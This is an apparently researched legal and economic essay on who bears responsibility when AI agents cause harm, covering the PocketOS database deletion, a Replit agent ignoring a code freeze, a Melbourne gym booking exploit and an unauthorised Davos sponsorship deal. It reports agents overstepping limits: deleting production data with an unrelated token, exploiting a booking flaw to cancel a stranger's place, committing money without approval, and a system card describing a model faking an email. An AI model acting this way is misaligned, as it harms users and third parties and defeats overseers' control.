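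Railway also had a safeguard that covered only volumes deleted in its dashboard, which users had 48 hours to restore. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident.

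Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and the backups. Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the old deletion route had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway promised to make the choice of token clearer. Its reply covered the recovery and repairs but did not address compensation.

Cursor could have stopped the request before it left PocketOS's computers. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation that can block commands that would damage a production system, and Crane wrote that PocketOS had added its own explicit safety rules. Those rules were text for the model to read. To enforce them, Cursor's program would have had to recognise that an ordinary-looking web request would delete a disk. That is harder than spotting the word "delete" in a typed command, but a company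 that sells guardrails could do it. Crane also pointed to a case from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent carried on despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

Anthropic had reason to expect such behaviour from the model. Its system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), published in February 2026, described tests in which researchers made a task impossible and watched whether the model worked around the obstacle without asking. Opus 4.6 frequently did, and unlike earlier models, it did so even when its standing instructions discouraged it. In one example, the email it was supposed to forward did not exist, so it wrote one and sent it. These tests used on-screen programs, not a coding tool like Cursor, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant hacking opportunities,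 such as grabbing credentials. But Anthropic had also noticed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in its own internal use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

A few days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model behaved better in tests than most earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.6. But Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and signals inside the model indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions at the time. In September 2026, an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026,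 *'I broke something'*).

### The cheapest cost avoider

All four parties could have done something to prevent the loss, so deciding who should pay requires a way to choose among them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the least cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution next time, and the combined cost of accidents and prevention stays as low as possible. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. This matters for lay builders, who may be able to buy a precaution cheaply but not know that they need it.

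The principle differs from the ordinary test for negligence, which is whether a particular defendant took reasonable care. American judges sometimes express that test as a formula: a precaution is worth taking if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. Several parties can fail this test at once, and the cheapest cost avoider is whichever of them had the lowest *B* for the same protection.

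No party has published its costs, so the figures below are rough assumptions. They value an hour of anybody's work at $100.

| Precaution | Who could take it | Rough cost | Effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token that can change domains and nothing else | Railway builds it, the customer selects it | $40,000 once for Railway (400 hours), $17 for each customer (10 minutes) | The deletion request fails |
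| A two-day delay before deletion | Railway | $8,000 once (80 hours), plus some storage | PocketOS undoes the deletion |
| A separate backup | PocketOS | $320 in the first year (2 hours, then $10 a month) | PocketOS loses only the data since the last copy |
| Approval of every command | Cursor provides it, the user responds | $4,000 a year for each user (40 requests a day at 15 seconds each) | The deletion stops if the user reads the request |

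The backup looks cheapest if one considers only PocketOS. If losing the database would cost a firm $30,000, a $320 backup is worth buying once the yearly chance of such a loss exceeds about 1.1%. That is an easy decision for a company that holds other businesses' bookings. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* shows that at least one other Railway customer added a ready-made backup template to a project straight after reading Crane's post.

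The ranking changes when costs are counted across all of Railway's customers. If 10,000 of them keep a database there, separate backups for everyone would cost $3.2 million in the first year, while the delay would cost $8,000 once, or 80 cents per customer. Even $8,000 may be too high, because Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard and needed only days to extend it beyond the dashboard. Railway was therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this accident by a wide margin.

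A confirmation step is a worse option than its popularity suggests. Crane wanted hosts to require a person's approval, by text message for example, for every destructive request. But many companies run scripts that create and delete volumes overnight, when nobody is there to approve anything, and Abdelwahab noted that such scripts rely on the API carrying out their requests. A delay lets the scripts keep working. Requiring approval only for rare, irreversible actions would cost far less than the $4,000 in the table, if the software can recognise those actions.

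Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses are failures of the tools, not the agents. Madden's company, Prisma, makes database tools. For years its software offered to reset a database with a single keystroke, after warning that all data would be lost. The software now blocks the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. Prisma has a product to sell, but its change suggests that toolmakers can block the worst commands without requiring approval for every command.

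One objection is that every missing precaution looks cheap after the accident, and protecting all of Railway's many functions that could do damage would cost much more than $8,000. This would be a good defence if nobody had noticed the gap, but an employee described it exactly in the support thread. Another objection is that customers who know the host will pay may stop making backups. A court can deal with that by reducing the compensation of a customer who failed to take an obvious precaution, which seems fairer than leaving the whole loss with either side.

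The principle is also hard to apply to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can say what it would have cost to make Opus 4.6 less inclined to work around obstacles, or how much useful persistence the model would have lost. A fix in the model would protect users of every host and coding tool, so even a very expensive one might cost little per person. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to show why a provider might still spend too little. A provider that bears only part of the harm gains only part of the benefit from preventing it. The paper concerns agents that act inside a user's online accounts, and its figures are illustrative, but a company whose agents can delete other people's data has the same incentive.

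Lemkin's case is simpler, because Replit was clearly better placed to weigh the risk under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test. Replit could separate test data from live data for all its users, and it began doing so over a weekend. Lemkin could have exported a copy of the database each evening at little expense, but only if he had known that the agent could reach it and that a freeze did not lock anything.

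### Final responsibility for the whole chain

Burgess reaches a different result with the Downstream Principle, under which responsibility depends on who chose to accept each service, regardless of what prevention would have cost. The agent's owner is responsible for protecting the user from harm and fixing any problems that involve third parties, but the "final responsibility" for using the chain at all stays with the end user. Burgess compares receiving a service to catching a ball, because the thrower cannot make the catch happen. A receiver who depends on a service can also accept it from several providers in case one fails, which is in effect an argument for the separate backup.

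The PocketOS case gives this view considerable support. Nobody else had chosen to combine Cursor, Opus 4.6 and Railway, or knew that a file within the agent's reach held a powerful token. Railway received a valid request with a valid token and could not tell from the request that a coding agent had sent it to solve an unrelated problem. PocketOS also earned money from the chain, while the rental companies had no say in its design. Between PocketOS and those companies, both approaches place responsibility on PocketOS, because it could buy a backup far more easily than each rental company could.

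The argument is weaker when applied beyond the rental companies. Burgess's rule applies to every receiver, and the last party to receive the deletion request was Railway, whose system did not have to accept an irreversible order at once. Burgess also excuses a provider only if it makes its best effort to keep its advertised promises, and Cursor had advertised guardrails against this kind of damage. The principle therefore assigns some of the responsibility to these companies rather than all of it to the user.

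Someone who chooses a chain also doesn't necessarily choose each of its hidden properties. Crane decided to store a token for changing domains, but did not knowingly store one that could delete the company's database. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that the agent broke its written rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". "Handed" is too strong. PocketOS may well have been careless to leave the token where the agent could find it, but it had not given the agent that token for the job. Brinsa argues more convincingly that the software did not supply its own power, and quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission, objecting to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Calling an agent "rogue" does not explain who left the token there or who made deletion instant.

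If Lemkin had final responsibility, he would bear a great deal of risk with very little choice. He bought one product from one company rather than assembling a chain, and that company had decided what the agent could reach. His instruction to freeze everything was about as much control as a person without technical training could be expected to exercise, but the product did not enforce it. He could have avoided the loss by not using Replit, but Replit was selling the service to people like him.

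The two views are easier to combine if they answer different questions. PocketOS owed the rental companies help on Saturday morning, regardless of who caused the failure, because they had paid PocketOS to keep their bookings. It could then try to recover its own costs from Railway, the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Crane had contacted lawyers before the data was restored, and afterwards wrote that he wanted to work with Railway to improve its tools. If he had sued, a contractual cap on damages or the rule against recovering pure economic loss might still have left PocketOS with most of the costs.

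## A gym booking in Melbourne that became a break-in

The companies affected by the PocketOS deletion had contracts to argue about. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported a much smaller Australian case in which an agent took something from a stranger who had no contract with the agent's owner. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

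The owner, whom ABC called Andrew, used OpenClaw as a personal assistant and ran it on one of Anthropic's Claude models. He found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked the agent to do it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Within minutes the agent reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Schneier (2026) puts this at several weeks in *AI Genie in the Wild*, while Axios and Information Age say months.

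Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the first person's place on the list and told Andrew, "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Andrew asked it to put the person back, but the booking system returned an error. The agent apologised and said it should have tried a "dry-run", a rehearsal that changes nothing, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. Andrew later had the agent report the flaw to the company that supplies the booking software.

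Most of this account relies on Andrew's word and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers suspected him of advertising. The Australian government's notice about the case repeats ABC's report without adding any findings. The city is also slightly uncertain because it comes from OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an incident summary that an AI system wrote.

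Andrew's job also makes him an imperfect example of a lay builder. AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from an Australian cyber security organisation, describes him as a technology professional. But someone without technical training could have typed the same things he did.

### Four candidates for the blame

The Next Web lists the user, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the gym as candidates for responsibility. The gym probably bought its booking system ready-made, so the software supplier matters more than the gym.

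The agent's message to Andrew said the system had no checks on "cancelling other people's reservations". A booking system should refuse a cancellation unless the request comes from the account that holds the place. The supplier could add that check once for every gym it serves, while a gym could probably do little except complain or switch products. Under Calabresi's test, the supplier looks like the cheapest cost avoider by far. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had found the weakness, not created it.

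The supplier can fairly reply that a missing check does not give anyone permission to remove people from a list. It may also have judged the risk correctly a few years ago, when few people with the skill to find such a flaw wanted to jump a gym queue. Now anyone who wants a class can use an agent that has that skill. In the formula *B* < *P* × *L*, the cost of the check (*B*) has stayed the same while the probability of harm (*P*) has risen, so a small supplier may now owe its users a precaution it could once reasonably skip.

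Some of those suppliers will be lay builders themselves. A reader of Schneier's blog described a family friend with no background in software who is building a website to manage rentals of a holiday home. Someone like that could use one agent to write the site and then be harmed by another.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility depends partly on the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, identifies it as Opus 4.6. That model also deleted PocketOS's database, and it had often worked around obstacles in Anthropic's tests. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that nobody had specified the exact model and that the newest models from the top labs would usually refuse to do this. If both are right, Anthropic knew of the tendency and a safer model may have been available. But a builder who picks an older model may not know that it is more likely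 to break rules.

Steinberger called the case "pretty fun" and said it could have happened with any agent program. That may be true, but OpenClaw would still have the weakness. Shafiabady thought OpenClaw gave a model tools and freedom to plan without strong guardrails. Its developers would have difficulty blocking a request to cancel a stranger's place because it looks much like a request to cancel one's own. A rule requiring approval for every change at an outside service would have caught it, but would also have interrupted the owner for each ordinary booking.

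### What Andrew knew when he asked again

Australia's federal Criminal Code contains two offences that nearly fit these facts, and the state of Victoria has similar ones. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it, and carries up to two years in prison. The offender must intend the access or modification and know that it is unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification that impairs data and carries up to ten years. The offender must also know that the modification is unauthorised, but need only be reckless about the impairment, meaning aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification.

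Acting through an agent is no defence in itself. Under the Code, a person causes a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and a court could easily find that Andrew's request did. It would be harder to call him an accomplice. According to the legal journal Just Security, secondary liability covers those who help or encourage others to commit a crime, and Andrew had no other person to help or encourage. The prosecution would have to show that he committed the offence himself, with the agent as his tool, so the case would depend on his state of mind.

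His first request was innocent. People often ask assistants to book classes, and he learned only afterwards that the agent had bypassed the limit. His second request is harder to defend, because by then he knew that the agent could get past the gym's rules and would do so without asking him, and he was asking for something that gyms don't normally let members do for themselves. One of Schneier's readers wondered why the result alarmed him, given that he had asked to move up.

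The best argument for Andrew is that he asked whether something was possible. A chatbot would have replied yes or no, but the agent tested the idea by cancelling a real person's place. He might also have imagined that the agent would reorder the list, which would have moved the others down without removing anybody. His attempt to reverse the cancellation fits that account, but it came too late to prove what he had been thinking. On these facts he probably suspected, but did not know, that the agent would break another rule, and suspicion alone is not enough for either offence. However, a court may infer knowledge from what somebody has been told. If he had replied "carry on until I'm first", he would have known exactly what the agent was going to do and whom it would affect.

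The missing check could help Andrew in another way. Section 478.1 protects only "restricted" data, meaning data behind an access control system. A defence lawyer could argue that the waiting list was not restricted if the system let any member cancel any place. The prosecution would answer that members presumably had to log in first. Section 477.2 has no such requirement, so the argument would not defeat the more serious charge. There is no sign that the police have charged Andrew.

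### Whether a careful user would have seen it coming

A person can be negligent without knowing they are doing anything wrong. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act, the claimant must show that the defendant knew or ought to have known of the risk, that the risk was not insignificant, and that a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it.

No Australian court seems to have applied these rules to an AI agent yet. The law firm Mallesons' *Agentic AI* compares agents with employees. An employer is generally not liable when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", but an AI agent is an IT system, so its owner cannot count on that excuse. Mallesons advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their agents do. It expects courts in negligence cases to look at the safeguards and the amount of human oversight. The firm was writing for businesses, and a court would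 presumably expect less of a man using an agent at home. Its discussion of negligence was also mainly about physical damage.

It would be hard to find Andrew careless for the first request, because a reasonable person who asks for a gym class does not expect the assistant to look for a security flaw. The harm from the second request was easier to foresee, because Andrew already had one example of the agent's methods. Courts require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. Moving one person up a waiting list also affects the people ahead. Andrew could have asked the agent to explain its method before it changed anything or, more safely, set up a step that blocked changes until he confirmed them, if he knew how.

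His job counts against him here, because a court could expect someone who works with AI products to understand this better than a lay builder would. A florist, for example, would have a better argument that when the agent reported a clever way to book early, it sounded like good service.

Even so, the stranger would have little to claim. The Next Web reported that the agent cancelled a booking, but the agent's message and the government's notice both refer to a waiting list, so the stranger lost a chance at a place in a class, worth perhaps a few dollars. If the same two requests had involved a waiting list for a specialist doctor, they could have done serious harm, and it would then be worth going to court over whether that harm was foreseeable.

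The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, responded the day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that might affect other users or outside services. It also said that organisations running online services should expect agents to find flaws quickly and on a large scale, and that software developers should scan their products for vulnerabilities and check who is using those products.

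The first part of this advice would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class seems very low-risk. The recommendation about other users fits his case exactly. It may also affect later cases, since someone whose agent harms a stranger after 11 August 2026 will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That would be a little unfair to people who have never heard of the ASD, and a court would have to decide how much of its advice an ordinary user ought to know.

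### Why American hacking law struggles with an agent

If the gym had been in Chicago, prosecutors would have turned first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers it clear that a person who knowingly exploits a flaw to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime. The firm finds the question harder when an agent does so while pursuing an assigned goal, using methods it was not authorised to use.

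The difficulty is proving intent. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Justice Department expects its prosecutors to show that the accused knew, when acting, the facts that put the access off limits. Andrew did not know those facts when he made his first request, and whether he knew them when he made the second is as debatable in America as in Australia.

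One part of the CFAA does mention recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that it could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. But the provision only covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Intentional access is hard to prove when an agent has chosen the route.

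Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose program spread across a network and caused damage without further direction from him. The comparison is limited because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, even if he did not mean to disable them, while Andrew was trying to make a gym booking.

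A federal appeal court in California considered a similar question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser contains an agent that can shop for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and won an injunction, which the appeal court rejected in the summer of 2026. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that under the CFAA a person, not the agent, does the accessing. Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person. In the gym case, that would most naturally be the man who typed the request, but whether he committed a crime still depends on what he knew.

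Lawyers disagree on whether earlier incidents make a later hack by an agent a "knowing" one. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it had not known this was possible. Kajunju thinks that after several such incidents, the next one is at least "knowing". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge over such hacks under the present statute. Bailey's position seems safer, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to break into a particular system. Kajunju's argument is also much stronger against a model provider, which can study incidents among all its customers, than against somebody who owns one agent.

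Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must show that somebody violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. Most civil claims also require losses of at least $5,000, far more than a place on a gym's waiting list is worth. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* suggests that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

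### The Senate hearing and the AI Agent Accountability Act

On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called agents a product and said those who make one recklessly should answer for serious harm, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

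Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind. He saw more promise in ordinary state liability law and in the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He recommended strict liability for both when an agent causes serious injury or death. A deployer could well be a lay builder, who would then have to pay for such harm even if they had been careful.

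Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act in the same week. It followed several hacks by AI agents, the best known being the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would amend the CFAA, and 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives a test for each of two parties:

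- **Operators** would be liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking, and know or should know that their agent is capable of it.

Both would face criminal and civil liability. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

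The operator's test is odd as 葉 describes it, because an agent has no state of mind and so cannot really be reckless. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly. The two versions could lead to different results in the gym case. If the operator must know that the agent will cause damage, Andrew is probably not liable, since he had seen it break a booking limit but never harm anyone. If reckless deployment is enough, a prosecutor could argue that he was aware of a substantial risk after the first exploit and let the agent continue without a confirmation step. Either way, the first request alone should not make him liable.

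A test based on the operator's knowledge also gives a better defence to owners who supervise their agents less. Andrew would be in a stronger position if he had never read the agent's report about the booking limit. Liability for recklessness does not entirely solve this, since it also generally requires some awareness of the risk. The developer's test avoids the problem because it depends on what the developer should have known.

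Under that test, Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that its models can hack. On 30 July, less than two weeks before ABC's report, it disclosed that several of them had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. A prosecutor could use Steinberger's remark that newer models usually refuse such actions to help show that better safeguards were possible. Anthropic could reply that no model refuses every time, and that a cancellation in a gym's booking system hardly looks like an attack.

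OpenClaw's developers might also count as developers of the agent. By August 2026 they had plenty of warning about what agents could do. But many contributors are presumably unpaid, and threatening a volunteer with prosecution over a default setting would be harsh. The foundation that looks after OpenClaw would be a more sensible defendant. Hawley's speeches are about big technology companies, and a bill written with those companies in mind could easily be unfair to open-source projects.

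The bill's prospects are uncertain, and reports conflict on whether it has been introduced. Roll Call called it upcoming on 1 October, and LaCasse wrote a day later of plans to introduce it, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had already introduced it. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about competition with China, and the White House had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which President Trump called "morally binding". Representative Lori Trahan has a rival draft that would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

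## A sponsorship deal in Davos that the user never approved

The agent in Melbourne took something from a stranger. Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised a stranger money, and he woke up to a bill.

Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and politicians in Davos, Switzerland. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in an article that ran in Malaysia as The Star's *AI agents* (2026), that he asked an agent one January evening to arrange this and went to bed. The agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland it succeeded, but it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman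 told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

The agent ran on Tasklet, a hosted platform built by Shortwave. According to the Times, the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Both accounts could be right. For example, instructions to get him on a stage in Davos and to limit spending would conflict if only sponsor slots were left. A court would want to read the prompt first, but neither report prints it.

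Nobody seems to have gone to court. The organisers had a simpler way to put pressure on Heyneman, because they controlled the door.

### Actual and apparent authority

If a human assistant had made this deal, the law of agency would decide whether the deal bound Heyneman. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law written by a body of senior lawyers and judges. The Restatement distinguishes two kinds of authority.

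Under Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. A program has no beliefs, so a court would probably ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood the same message. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the evidence to include the user's commands, settings and permission switches, as well as anything the user has repeatedly let the agent do. An assistant at a tiny company who was told to find a speaking slot would not assume that a $31,000 deal was allowed. The seller would have a better argument if Heyneman had spent months letting the agent buy expensive conference packages.

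Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. The agent's own assurances are not enough, however convincing. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, describes two cases in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. In *CSX v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to buy old railway cars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay, reasoning that if an email address were enough, a night watchman could commit the company to the same contracts as its president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company's representative hired singers on the usual terms, although the company had privately told him to promise payment only out of the takings. The company had to honour the usual terms because the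 singers had no reason to suspect such an odd restriction.

The seller in Davos would rely on *Kidd*. If companies commonly pay to speak at conferences, it is normal for a founder's representative to agree to a sponsorship. Heyneman would rely on *CSX*, and his argument is probably stronger because the deal was large, and anyone selling a $31,000 package can ask for a signature. But in both cases the outsider knew there was a representative. If the AI agent texted in Heyneman's name, the seller may have thought he was talking to Heyneman himself, and so would not have known there was a representative whose authority he could question.

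A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits, which lawyers call ratification. Heyneman avoided this by saying that he could not pay. If he had appeared on the stage that came with the sponsorship, he could hardly have refused to pay for it. He did pay €4,000, but that was for attending, so it does not look like acceptance of the larger deal.

### A law written for reordering books

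DeMott would not apply these rules to Heyneman's agent, because a program is only an instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way the user did not expect, the user faces the same consequences as with any other instrument.

Treating an AI agent like a fax machine is harder on the user than applying the law of agency. Under agency law, an employer may not be bound by a promise an employee had no authority to make. The owner of a fax machine has no such defence, because a machine has no authority to exceed and whatever it sends counts as the owner's own message.

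The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, rests on the same view. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, a rule that applies in Heyneman's home state under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A program can also make a contract with a person. The Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the drafters' official comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agents.

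Being asleep is therefore no defence, but Heyneman did not necessarily owe the $31,000, because the Act leaves the terms of a contract, and most questions about mistakes, to ordinary law. The Act's rule for a person dealing with a program also assumes that the person knows, or has reason to know, that their action will cause the program to complete the deal. That fits a shopper clicking "buy" much better than a businessman exchanging texts with a program he may have taken for a founder.

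The Act does let an individual cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy whatever they received, as instructed, and must not have benefited from it. A contract cannot remove this right. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's website and never sees a confirmation screen could use this rule.

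Heyneman could not use the provision, because his own software made the deal and he made no error himself while dealing with the seller's software. The official comment limits the provision to errors by individuals. An error by the program is a "system error", and the general law of mistake governs it unless the parties had agreed on a procedure to catch it. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that people may be able to avoid purchases by their own agents if they had no opportunity to correct an error. That would be a sensible rule, but it conflicts with the limit in the comment.

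Under that law, a party who made a mistake alone can usually get out of the contract only if the mistake was about something basic, it had a large effect on the deal, and they did not bear the risk of it. They must also show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Heyneman could argue that a five-figure promise by text message from an unknown company should have made the businessman wonder whether it was a mistake. The businessman could answer that anyone who sends an unsupervised program to negotiate overnight has accepted the risk of what it agrees to. I expect the outcome would depend on the messages, especially any in which the agent hesitated over the price or said it was a bot.

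The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a computer that orders more goods when stock information falls within set parameters. They wrote that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. That is convincing when the owner has chosen the supplier, the quantity and the trigger, but Heyneman chose none of these. A court could find his consent in the "use" of the agent only by treating delegation as agreement to any result. The drafters did foresee programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

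All of this assumes American law, but the seller was in Switzerland, and a Swiss court would probably apply Swiss law. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a person who by mistake promised far more than they intended can get out of the contract. If their own carelessness caused the mistake, they normally have to compensate the other side for losses from relying on the deal. It is unclear how these rules apply to a promise made by a program. Applying them here would be fair, though, because the organisers could recover any wasted expenses without collecting the full 24,000 francs for a sponsorship that never took place.

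### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The same problem arose in a 2024 Canadian case in which the business owned the software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

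British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz summarise the reasoning as holding that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

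The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had authority to change the airline's fares.

The Davos case differs from Air Canada's in ways that weaken the argument for making Heyneman answer for his agent as the airline did for its chatbot. Air Canada had put its chatbot in front of the public to answer questions like Moffatt's, and only the airline could be expected to know its own policy. In Davos the outsider was a professional, a businessman who knew what sponsorships cost and how companies normally sign for them, while Heyneman was an individual using a product he had not designed. The organisers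 had also probably lost little by the time Heyneman told them he could not pay, whereas Moffatt had already paid the full fare.

The decision does not bind other courts. Some businesses take responsibility without a court ruling. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the head of an online company who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. An individual who owes $31,000 may not be able to do the same.

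### If the agent had held a bank card

Heyneman had a major advantage because the agent had promised money but, as far as anyone has reported, had not paid it. The organisers had to seek payment from him. If the agent had had access to a payment card, it could have paid overnight, and Heyneman would have had to try to get the money back.

In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it usually loses no more than $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement showing it may have to bear all later losses that a report would have prevented.

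These limits probably do not help with an agent that overspends. A transfer is not "unauthorised" if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission they were given. An AI agent is not a "person" under the regulation, but this doesn't help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the consumer gave the card to the company behind the agent, that company is a person that exceeded its permission, so the consumer is still liable.

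A consumer has no claim against the bank when their agent buys the wrong thing, but they should have a good one if a thief tricks the agent into revealing their card number and then uses it. CBS News quotes Bretton Auerbach, the founder of a New York startup, warning that a fake website could get an agent to paste in a card number. The consumer would never have authorised the thief's transfer, and the regulation treats a card obtained by fraud much like a stolen one.

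Credit cards come under a different law, which limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the limit does not cover use with apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), the cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate ran up about $5,300, and an Alabama appeal court held that the $50 limit did not protect the cardholder because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Telling an agent to "stay under $500" probably wouldn't limit what the user owes the card company either.

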